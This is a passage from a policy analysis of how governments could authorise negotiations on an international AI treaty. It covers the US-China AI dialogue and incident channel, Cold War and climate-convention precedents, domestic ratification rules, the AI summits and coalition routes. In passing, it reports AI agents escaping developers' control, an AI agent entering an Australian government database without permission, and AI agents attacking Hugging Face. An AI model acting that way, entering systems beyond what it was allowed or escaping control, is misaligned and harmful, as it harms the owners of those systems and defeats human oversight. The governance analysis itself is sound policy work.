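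A global treaty modelled on those two texts would be easy for the EU to accept, since European companies would have to change little and their competitors might have to change more. The EU would find a stricter treaty harder to accept. In 2026 it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, although the Act's transparency rules took effect in August as planned. Governments that have just given their companies more time will be reluctant to promise tougher rules at the UN.

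| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred forum | Direct talks with China; groups of chosen partners | The UN; its own new organisation | UN bodies for evidence and discussion; the Council of Europe for a treaty |
| Preferred form | Voluntary | Shared rules and standards, with their legal force left vague | Binding, with details in EU law |
| Main aim | To keep American developers ahead | Access to technology and an equal say | Protection of rights and a level field for companies |
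| Probable sticking point | Any outside body with power over American companies | Terms that leave American chip controls untouched | Terms that conflict with the AI Act |

All three use similar language about human control. Xi wants AI "always" to remain under human control, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has talked of keeping human judgement in command, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. All three might support a narrow mandate, for example one covering only warnings about systems that had escaped their developers' control. They would still have to decide whether the resulting agreement would be binding, and whether it would apply to military and intelligence agencies, which run some of the systems that most worry other governments.

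Chips would be the hardest item to keep off the agenda. China would probably ask for relief from American export controls in return for accepting limits on AI, because the controls already stop it from buying the best chips and the United States faces no similar limit. The United States regards the controls as a national security matter and has refused to negotiate over them alongside limits on AI.

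### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism during talks in the United States in September, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. Chip export controls were not discussed, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

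At the end of Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the two governments announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts quoted in the CBS article saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups, which could help keep disputes from escalating.

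ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official versions together, which match almost word for word except for the forum's name. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said that both sides had agreed to the American term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but in a treaty the term would define the scope, and "superintelligence" usually means something much narrower than AI.

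The more serious gap is that neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Nor have they said who will staff the channel or what a government should do after it receives an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A warning that an AI agent has escaped would be of limited use if the other government suspected that someone had sent the agent deliberately.

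### Whether the dialogue met in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with Chinese state television, set out a more demanding list in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* after speaking to someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. It suggested that the two governments define "major risk", grade risks by severity, and agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would follow if a government failed to report one. It also called for more countries' voices to be heard.

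That list covers most of what a small treaty would contain. Deadlines and consequences for missing them go well beyond best practices. A definition of major risk would help any later negotiation, bilateral or global.

Less is on record from November. As of the 17th, the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on the 19th, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was a small change in tone from September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails at all.

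China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks, but it mentions no guardrails, mechanism or next step. On the same day, Trump told the APEC leaders that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

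Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, or any result from one, by early December. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next round as scheduled for that month. It did so in a commentary by Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which proposed that the governments turn to what developers must do before releasing a system. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Either way, they have not published the definitions that the channel needs.

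Earlier talks between the United States and China give reason for caution. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but did not hold a second round before President Biden left office. The most concrete result of that period was the two leaders' agreement in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The current AI dialogue also depends on the wider relationship between the United States and China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Analysts told CNA that the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington could all test the truce (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Because the AI talks grew out of the trade talks, a quarrel over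 tariffs could easily stop both. The next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Ng expects the two leaders to meet again (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

### How a bilateral deal could lead to a wider treaty, or replace it

The Cold War provides examples of both outcomes. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963. That July, after years of unsuccessful talks, they and the United Kingdom took less than two weeks in Moscow to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They then opened it to all states, and more than 100 signed. Nobody outside the three governments had given them a mandate for the Moscow talks.

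The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave other countries a larger role. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons then demanded changes, including a commitment by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the resulting treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. If the United States and China ever submitted identical drafts on AI, most of the difficulties over a mandate would disappear, though other countries might complain that the two had already settled the main points.

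The 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on avoiding incidents at sea worked, and other countries copied it in their own agreements with Moscow, but nobody turned it into a global treaty. The two navies could keep their ships apart without anyone else's help. By contrast, both superpowers wanted other countries to accept limits too under the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

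For AI, this suggests that a modest US-China deal is more likely than an ambitious one to replace a wider treaty. A telephone line between the two governments needs no other participants, and both could cite it as a reason not to open talks at the UN. But if they agreed to limit the training of the most powerful systems, each would want to stop companies from moving that training to a third country. They would therefore need other governments' consent, and those governments could ask for access to AI in return.

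Even an incident channel affects other countries more than a naval agreement does. Australia had an AI agent in a government database, and it would not have learned this from an alert between Washington and Beijing. The closest precedent for a broader arrangement is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Sweden detected radiation from the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 before the Soviet Union admitted to the accident. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then had experts draft the treaty, which states adopted in September and which entered into force in October. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it.

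States agreed on the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident quickly because it required them only to report accidents that might affect other countries, and because the IAEA already existed to receive the reports. It also made reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, so military secrecy did not delay agreement. An AI version would need a similar exemption to attract the leading powers. It would also lack an obvious organisation to receive reports and an agreed way to measure how serious an incident was. The US-China dialogue could help with measurement if it ever produced shared definitions.

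### Who can authorise talks at home

A government that wants a treaty must also satisfy its own constitution, both to start negotiating and to join the result.

| | Who authorises negotiations | Who approves a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The President, through the State Department | The President, after two thirds of the senators present agree; for some agreements, both houses of Congress or the President alone |
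| China | The State Council, the central government's cabinet | The National People's Congress Standing Committee for important treaties; the State Council for many others |
| European Union | The Council of the EU, where member governments vote | The Council, usually with the European Parliament's consent |

An American president can open treaty talks without asking Congress. Under an internal State Department procedure called Circular 175, the Secretary of State or a senior deputy authorises negotiations after a legal review. Joining a treaty is much harder, because 34 of the 100 senators can defeat it. The United States helped lead the negotiations on the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, far short of the two thirds required.

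The United States can join an international agreement without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress can approve one by simple majorities in both houses, as it does for most trade deals and as it did in 1972 for an interim limit on American and Soviet nuclear missiles. A president can also join some agreements alone if existing law allows the government to carry them out. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement that way in 2016, and President Trump has since withdrawn the country from it twice.

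The US President could probably set up an incident channel on his own authority, but not a limit on training. Companies would have to obey that limit, so Congress would almost certainly need to pass a law. If the limit also applied to the armed forces, an American arms control statute would bar the government from committing to any militarily significant reduction without a treaty or legislation. Congress can also obstruct cooperation through the budget. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from spending money on most bilateral work with China, and it could similarly block spending on joint testing of AI models.

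China's formal procedure is simpler. Under a 1990 law on treaties, the Foreign Ministry, alone or with another ministry, submits a proposal to negotiate, and the State Council decides. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress then ratifies the most important treaties. In practice the Communist Party's leadership decides beforehand, so an agreement with Xi counts for more than a promise by any other official. But even Xi's agreement does not guarantee ratification. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, and has shown little interest in doing so before the United States does.

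Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Commission recommends negotiations, and the Council of the EU authorises them, names the negotiator and can attach instructions. For most subjects a qualified majority is enough, which normally means at least 15 of the 27 member countries, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Commission asked for authority to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention in August 2022 and received it that November, seven months after the drafting committee's first meeting.

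Including military AI would complicate matters further, because national security remains each member state's own responsibility and the Council normally decides on foreign and security policy by unanimity. The EU could negotiate alone on rules for commercial AI, where it has legislated. A treaty that also covered armed forces would probably need all 27 member states to take part in their own right, and one reluctant government could delay it for years.

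### Whether a treaty matters without both leading powers

A limit on the most powerful AI systems would very likely need both the United States and China to agree. They have most of the relevant computing power, and neither is likely to restrain its companies if the other does not.

Other states can do more about what happens to their own people and computers. Many now want a say. AI came up in five statements in the General Assembly's debate in 2022, and in 128 of 194 in September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation saw AI governance move forward at three levels that week: the US-China deal, the UN's own processes, and coalitions of like-minded states.

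So far the largest coalitions have formed around one of the two leading powers, and countries have joined them for chips, investment and technology. France's declaration on frontier safety, which nine countries signed in November, is closer to what a treaty would need but is not binding. Governments' priorities help explain this pattern. In the consultations before the UN's first Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank help with skills and infrastructure first. Tanner and colleagues report that most other groups put safety first. A coalition that offered only restrictions would struggle to recruit members, and countries that depend on American chips would have the most to lose by joining.

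The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, is an encouraging example of how a treaty can put pressure on outsiders. Its members had to stop trading in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. China and India joined within five years, after richer members had also agreed to pay for the transition. But the United States and Western Europe, which made and used most of the chemicals, supported the protocol from the start. A coalition on AI would be trying to put the same pressure on the largest producer, which could respond with tariffs or by withholding chips.

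A group that included the EU, Japan, Australia and a few large developing countries might have a better chance with a modest demand. Its members could require any AI company selling in their markets to report promptly when one of the company's systems entered computers in a member country without permission. The public learned of the intrusion in Australia about three months after it happened, so the benefit to voters would be easy to explain. The United States would not have to ratify anything, because members would enforce the rule on companies through their own laws. The rule would not cover incidents that stayed inside an American or Chinese laboratory, although those could give the earliest warning of a dangerous system.

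## How the routes compare and how they can be combined

Sponsors of an AI treaty can use more than one route. The best guide to combining them is the 1992 climate convention, which governments authorised through a mixture of scientific conferences, G7 summits and General Assembly resolutions. Both the United States and China joined it, although the United States demanded major concessions in return for taking part.

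### The four routes side by side

| | General Assembly | G7 | G20 | Self-started process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose agreement sponsors need | More states for than against; two thirds on some subjects | Every member | Every member, by custom | A host and enough states to make the talks credible |
| Who can block a mandate | Half of those voting, or just over a third under a two-thirds rule | Any member | Any member, though most adopted a declaration without the United States in 2025 | Nobody outside the group |
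| Who has no seat | No UN member | About 160 UN members, if the EU speaks for its own | About 100 UN members, if the EU and African Union speak for theirs | States that reject the goal or stay away |
| Who writes the treaty | A committee open to all members | A host organisation such as the OECD | A host organisation such as the OECD or the UN | The core group, or one of its members |
| What the decision commits members to | Paying their share of any cost to the UN budget | A political promise | A political promise | A public promise to conclude the treaty |
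| Legitimacy with outsiders | High | Low | Moderate | Depends on who takes part |

The entry on blocking in the General Assembly is the most open to dispute. No state has a veto there, but the United States or China could do almost as much damage as a veto by staying away from negotiations on limits to frontier AI. Their absence would do less damage to negotiations on police use of facial recognition.

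The Assembly's high legitimacy rests on every state having a seat, but a seat is less useful to a government that cannot staff it. At the start of the climate talks, the negotiators agreed to pay for one delegate from each of 99 developing countries, according to *Thirty years on* (Weinger, 2023), a study based on recordings of the sessions. One delegate would have struggled to follow two working groups and the private meetings where much of the bargaining took place.

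The G7's low rating is fair for AI at present. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) cites a finding by the UN's advisory body on AI that 118 of 193 member states were not represented in seven major AI governance initiatives. Opening the drafting to outsiders would raise the G7's rating, as it did for the tax-avoidance convention.

A self-started process has roughly as much standing as the states in it. African countries made up about a third of the participants at the landmine conference in Oslo, so it was hard to call it a rich countries' project. Many outsiders would see an AI coalition of Europeans, Canada and Japan as essentially the G7.

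### How long the talks took

The table counts from the decision that opened each negotiation to the adoption of the text.

| Treaty | Mandate | Text adopted | Time | Opponents during the talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons ban | December 2016 | July 2017 | 7 months | Absent |
| Landmines | October 1996 | September 1997 | 11 months | Mostly absent; the United States left at the end |
| Cluster munitions | February 2007 | May 2008 | 15 months | Mostly absent |
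| Climate | December 1990 | May 1992 | 17 months | Present; others dropped binding targets |
| Tax avoidance | February 2015 | November 2016 | 21 months | Present, but able to opt out of many provisions |
| Arms trade | December 2009 | April 2013 | 40 months | Present, each with a veto until the end |
| Cybercrime | December 2019 | December 2024 | 60 months | Present, with enough votes to block |

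The three fastest negotiations each dealt with one kind of weapon, and the states most committed to keeping it mostly stayed away. The states that took part already agreed on the aim and could spend their time on the wording. The tax-avoidance talks had a narrow, technical subject and many optional provisions. In the two slowest negotiations, determined opponents took part and could block the text.

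The climate negotiations do not fit the pattern as neatly. The subject affected every economy and the main opponent of binding targets took part throughout, yet the negotiators finished in under 17 months. Leaders were due to sign the convention in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, and the negotiators met that deadline by giving up binding targets, the provision that divided them most.

Seven cases cannot support many more conclusions than these. The table includes only talks that produced a text. The plastics talks, which opened in March 2022, have not produced one, and including them would make UN mandates look slower. The starting dates are also debatable. The landmine talks took three months if counted from the Brussels Declaration, and the arms trade talks took more than six years if counted from the first UN study. The pandemic delayed the cybercrime committee. Sponsors may also have chosen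 voting and small groups for subjects that were already easier to settle, in which case the procedure had less effect than it appears.

### Climate: from a scientific conference to the General Assembly

Scientists asked for political action on climate before most governments had a position. In June 1988 more than 340 people from 46 countries met in Toronto for a conference on the changing atmosphere. Weinger reports that about 60 per cent came from North America and only 20 were politicians. The rest included officials, scientists, campaigners and people from industry. The participants could not commit a government, so they were free to be specific. They called for a global convention and a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005.

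Later that year the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the IPCC, giving governments a scientific process that their own officials took part in.

Malta then brought the subject to the General Assembly, proposing an agenda item on the climate as part of the "common heritage of mankind", a law-of-the-sea term for resources that belong to everyone. In resolution 43/53 of December 1988, the Assembly instead called climate change a "common concern", which implied that the problem was shared but not that the climate was jointly owned. It endorsed the new panel and asked WMO and UNEP for recommendations on matters including elements for "a possible future international convention on climate". The text is in the International Court of Justice's *General Assembly resolutions on Protection of global climate*. WMO and UNEP were to collect material for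 a treaty that states might never agree, as was the expert group on autonomous weapons in 2023.

### Climate: the G7 names the treaty

The United States was not ready for a climate convention in March 1988, when an American official, William Nitze, told UNEP's governing council that governments first had to learn more about the effects of climate change and the possible responses. The US position had changed by the following summer, partly because other leaders had spoken out before President George H. W. Bush. According to a memorandum for the 1989 G7 summit, declassified and published by the National Security Archive (2026), a research institute in Washington, the leaders of Britain, France and Canada had taken strong environmental positions while the United States had "remained silent".

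In Paris in July 1989, the G7 leaders declared that a framework convention on climate change was "urgently required" to set out general principles. Protocols with concrete commitments could follow "as scientific evidence requires and permits", according to the text reproduced by the American Presidency Project. The leaders did not name anyone to draft the convention. Eight paragraphs later, they created the Financial Action Task Force and gave it a host for its first meeting and a deadline, so they were evidently able to start a process when they wanted to.

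The United States accepted the idea of a treaty at about the time it decided that the treaty should contain very little, which helps explain why it could agree to the Paris text. In a memorandum he prepared in August 1989, Nitze favoured the widest possible participation and a treaty modelled on the 1985 ozone convention, which contained broad principles of cooperation and avoided contentious provisions on liability, finance or enforcement.

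France, as the summit's host, sent the declaration to the Assembly's Second Committee, according to a United Nations document from December 1989. No more than three weeks later, the Assembly cited it in the preamble to resolution 44/207. It also cited declarations by the Commonwealth and by small island states, and a call for a convention by the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. The Assembly might well have acted without the G7, but the Paris declaration gave good reason to think that the United States would come to the talks.

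In Resolution 44/207, the Assembly recommended that the climate talks begin soon after the IPCC's first report and that members decide early in the next session how to run them. The resolution did not itself open the talks, but governments knew a year ahead when they would have to decide and which scientific findings they would have.

The G7's next summit, in Houston in July 1990, was more difficult. *Sustainable Development at the Houston Seven-Power Summit* (Kirton 1990), written two months later for a Canadian advisory body, describes the United States as being in a "minority of one". Germany wanted the others to endorse its national plan for cutting carbon dioxide. The leaders could not agree on targets, so they supported completing the convention in 1992, through talks run by UNEP and WMO. Canada's prime minister, Brian Mulroney, had apparently suggested this to Bush as a way around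 the dispute.

Environmental groups thought the Houston summit had been a waste of time. Kirton replies that G7 summits are most useful early on, when leaders can choose subjects, forums and deadlines, and that leaders very rarely agree on detailed targets there. That is a fair defence when the aim is a negotiating mandate, because Houston produced the deadline that the negotiators later met.

### Climate: why the General Assembly took over

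The talks were not held in the forum agreed in Houston. In September 1990, officials from 70 countries meeting in Geneva agreed by consensus on 20 recommendations for organising the talks, including the plan to write a broad convention first and detailed protocols later. Ministers from some 137 countries at the Second World Climate Conference, which ended on 7 November, then called for the talks to start early and finish by 1992, as Britain's environment secretary told Parliament (Hansard (1990)).

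The conference also exposed a dispute about who should run the negotiations. Richer countries treated climate change mainly as a scientific and environmental problem, while developing countries worried about poverty and economic growth. Boisson de Chazournes explains in *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* that developing countries thought the IPCC had neglected these concerns and rejected a negotiating committee under WMO and UNEP. They wanted the General Assembly, where they had a majority, to run the negotiations.

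They got it. The Assembly adopted resolution 45/212 without a vote on 21 December 1990, according to the UN General Assembly's *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1990). This was the negotiating mandate, and it was fairly complete:

- An Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, open to all members of the UN and its specialised agencies, would prepare "an effective framework convention on climate change, containing appropriate commitments".
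- It would first meet in Washington in February 1991, in sessions of no more than two weeks, and should finish before the Rio conference in June 1992.
- UNEP and WMO would supply most of the secretariat's staff, so the two bodies kept a role after losing control.
- A voluntary fund would help developing countries attend.

Members left the decision rule to the committee. They did not define "appropriate commitments", so European governments could read the phrase as including binding targets and the American government could read it as excluding them. The plastics mandate was similarly ambiguous.

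### What American participation cost

The committee held five sessions, the last in two parts. The European Community, the EU's predecessor, and its members wanted a binding duty on industrialised countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. The United States, then the largest emitter, refused. The other delegations gave in because they thought a treaty without the United States would be worthless, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Negotiators OK Treaty to Curb Global Warming*. The convention gives developed countries only the "aim" of returning to 1990 levels. A later US government paper, also published by the National Security Archive, says the goal was non-binding because of the objection to firm commitments. It also says that stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere would require a "dramatic" 60 per cent cut in emissions.

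The Americans made concessions as well. Their chief negotiator, Robert Reinstein, said this was not the convention they would have wanted even two weeks earlier. The convention obliges the richest countries to help pay for developing countries' reporting and for measures to limit emissions, although Nitze's memorandum had left finance for later. Small island states did worse, as the convention left out the insurance scheme for damage from rising seas that Vanuatu had proposed on their behalf. Weinger notes that governments took another three decades to return formally to the idea of paying for such losses.

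On 9 May 1992 a UN official proposed that the 143 delegations adopt the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and they did so by applause. By the end of the Rio conference, 154 states and the European Community had signed it (UN Audiovisual Library of International Law, *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*). In October 1992 the United States became the first industrialised country to ratify it (Bush, 1992, *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification*). The convention entered into force in March 1994.

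The 1992 climate convention also let its parties authorise further negotiations themselves. Boisson de Chazournes writes that governments already knew in 1992 that their commitments were too weak. At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties opened negotiations on stronger ones without going back to the General Assembly. Those negotiations produced the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding emissions limits for developed countries. A framework convention on AI could give its parties the same power, which may be the best reason to accept a first treaty with limited commitments.

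The later climate record is discouraging, though. Other governments had weakened the 1992 convention to get the United States to join, then had to strengthen it without American participation. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force in February 2005, 14 years after the original mandate, and the United States never ratified it. In January 2026, President Trump announced that the country was withdrawing from the convention as well.

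They may still have been right in 1992. A stricter treaty without the United States could have stayed small, and it seems unlikely that nearly every country would have joined. But 14 years would be far too long for AI, because the systems that negotiators had in mind at the start would be obsolete long before any limit applied. Sponsors who choose a framework convention would need to start work on the first protocol at once, preferably with that requirement written into the mandate.

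### The AI summits as a step towards a treaty

The climate meetings of 1988 to 1990, the Ottawa conference on landmines and the Nuclear Security Summits brought governments together before any treaty talks had opened. The first two each led to a new treaty.

| | Climate meetings, 1988–1990 | Ottawa conference, 1996 | Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016 | AI summits, since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
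| Shared science | IPCC's first report | Little needed, because the injuries were plain | Little needed | International AI Safety Report |
| A named treaty | Framework convention on climate, from 1989 | Ban on antipersonnel mines | None new; an amendment already awaiting ratification | None |
| Core group | No single one; Malta, the G7 and small island states each pushed | Canada, Austria, Norway and others | The United States and later hosts | Successive hosts with different aims |
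| Drafting body | Negotiating committee, from 1991 | Austria | None for a treaty | None |
| Deadline for a treaty | June 1992 | End of 1997 | None | None |

The AI summits have the science but lack the other four. In some ways their science is better placed than the climate panel's was, because the International AI Safety Report appears about once a year and the UN's separate Scientific Panel can react quickly. The UN panel published a brief on the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face about two months after the incident, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

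But governments have not committed to deciding anything in response to these reports. In 1989 the Assembly recommended that talks begin once the climate panel had reported, so governments could expect the panel's report to lead to negotiations. Leaders have received each AI report and then moved on to the host's agenda. A future host could change this with little effort by getting governments to promise to decide, within six months of a particular edition, whether to open talks.

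Velasco and colleagues argue that the summits' mandate would be stronger if participants explicitly agreed on it. It is currently implicit, and each host has interpreted it differently. Oweke credits the summits with mobilising attention and money, but finds that governments have struggled to turn their promises into anything lasting.

The summits also compare poorly on speed. Governments went from the Toronto conference to a negotiating mandate in 30 months, but more than 37 months after Bletchley Park, the summit texts do not mention a treaty. The comparison is slightly unfair, because governments in 1988 had just finished a convention and a protocol on the ozone layer and could copy the design. AI negotiators have only the Council of Europe's convention, which was not designed for frontier systems.

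On this evidence, the AI summits resemble the nuclear security series more than either of the treaty processes. A single meeting could change this. The American government went from wanting more research to endorsing a climate convention in 16 months, and Canada turned an ordinary conference into a treaty process with a closing speech. But in both cases, a government with influence wanted the treaty, or at least wanted to be seen supporting one.

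### From a summit to the General Assembly

One way to repeat the climate sequence would be to start at the Geneva summit in June 2027. Leaders would first state in their text that the world needs a convention on a named AI subject and ask the General Assembly to prepare for it. Switzerland could then send the text to New York, as France did in 1989. Oweke sees early signs that the summit will concentrate on safety and security again, which would help, though the Swiss have not proposed a treaty.

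The Assembly would not have to open talks immediately. In December 2027 it could adopt a resolution like 44/207, asking for preparations and promising a decision after the Scientific Panel's 2028 report. A mandate could follow in December 2028. If negotiators then worked as fast as the climate negotiators did, they would have a text around May 2030.

This plan is most likely to fail over the sentence in the Geneva text. The American government opposes anything it regards as global governance of AI, and a host that wants every leader's signature will be tempted to drop the subject. Leaders who want a treaty could avoid this problem by issuing their own statement alongside the main text. One precedent is the Hague Declaration on the atmosphere, which 24 leaders or their representatives endorsed in March 1989. The United States did not endorse it, but the General Assembly still took note of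 it that December.

A separate statement would shift the risk to the General Assembly. Many of the governments most likely to sponsor limits on frontier AI voted against Russia's draft there in November 2026, and many of those that supported it are more interested in getting the technology than in limiting it. According to EconoTimes, Cuba said during the debate that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating and using AI as well as in setting the rules. A mandate would have to offer something to both groups.

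The climate sponsors managed this with careful wording. In resolution 44/207, the Assembly decided that negotiators should explore "assured access" to clean technology for developing countries, which put the subject on the agenda without promising to transfer any. Similar wording on computing power and AI models might win enough votes for a mandate. It would probably not bring in the United States, so this sequence suits a treaty on the uses of AI or on reporting incidents better than one that limits development.

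### From Washington and Beijing to the G20 and the UN

A treaty limiting frontier AI would more plausibly start with the two countries that have most of the computing power. They would first settle what counts as a serious AI incident and when one government must warn the other. They would then need to offer the same rules to all other countries. G20 leaders could endorse the subject and a date, perhaps under the British presidency in 2027, and the General Assembly could open the negotiations.

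The understanding between the US and China would show that both intended to take part. The G20 would bring in India, Japan, South Korea, the EU and other members with large markets or parts of the chip industry. The UN would give the remaining countries a say and could decide who should receive the warnings. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the US-China deal and the various coalitions "might eventually meet" in the UN's processes.

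This sequence would most likely fail at the start, because the two governments have yet to publish even the definitions that their incident channel needs. If they did agree on definitions, they might be satisfied with a private arrangement, unless it depended on what other countries did. It could, for example, if it covered escaped AI agents, which could run on computers in any country.

If Washington and Beijing did bring a joint text to the G20, its leaders should probably not try to choose the negotiating forum. Developing countries rejected the forum that the G7 endorsed at Houston, and they would be at least as suspicious of a text written by the two powers. The G20 step is also optional. If its members could not agree, the two powers could submit identical drafts directly to the UN, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did in a disarmament committee in 1967.

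Here too, a stricter treaty would be harder to agree. States could probably agree on a treaty that required only warnings, despite American objections to inspections and Chinese demands for chips. A treaty that limited training runs might lose most of its provisions to compromises over those issues.

### From a coalition to an open treaty

A group of willing states could start soonest. One government would announce a conference, name the subject and date, and invite only states that accepted both. The nine countries that signed France's declaration on frontier safety in November 2026 are an obvious starting point, but they would need partners from Latin America, and more from Asia and Africa than Japan, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. At the pace of the landmine and cluster munitions talks, a conference in mid-2027 could produce a text in the second half of 2028.

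The treaty would have to cover a subject on which members could act alone, such as a ban on particular uses or a duty on companies to report incidents in members' territory. Any state should be able to sign on equal terms from the first day. The Council of Europe's convention is a poor model in this respect, because countries that did not help draft it need an invitation to join. Once the text existed, the coalition could ask the General Assembly to welcome it and encourage other states to join.

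The coalition would probably run into trouble late, when members had to ratify the treaty and apply it to American companies. The members with the largest AI industries might leave first under American pressure. To prepare for this, the coalition could set a high threshold for entry into force so that no member had to face the pressure alone, but the treaty would then take longer to enter into force.

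Without the United States and China, the coalition could not limit frontier AI development. But it could produce definitions, a reporting format and a tested draft, which the two countries or the General Assembly might later adopt.

Governments can pursue two of these sequences at once. In 1989 the G7, the Non-Aligned Movement, the Commonwealth and several regional groups issued statements on climate, and the Assembly drew on them together. The risk is that a government that wants delay will insist on waiting for the slower forum, as opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons have done in Geneva.
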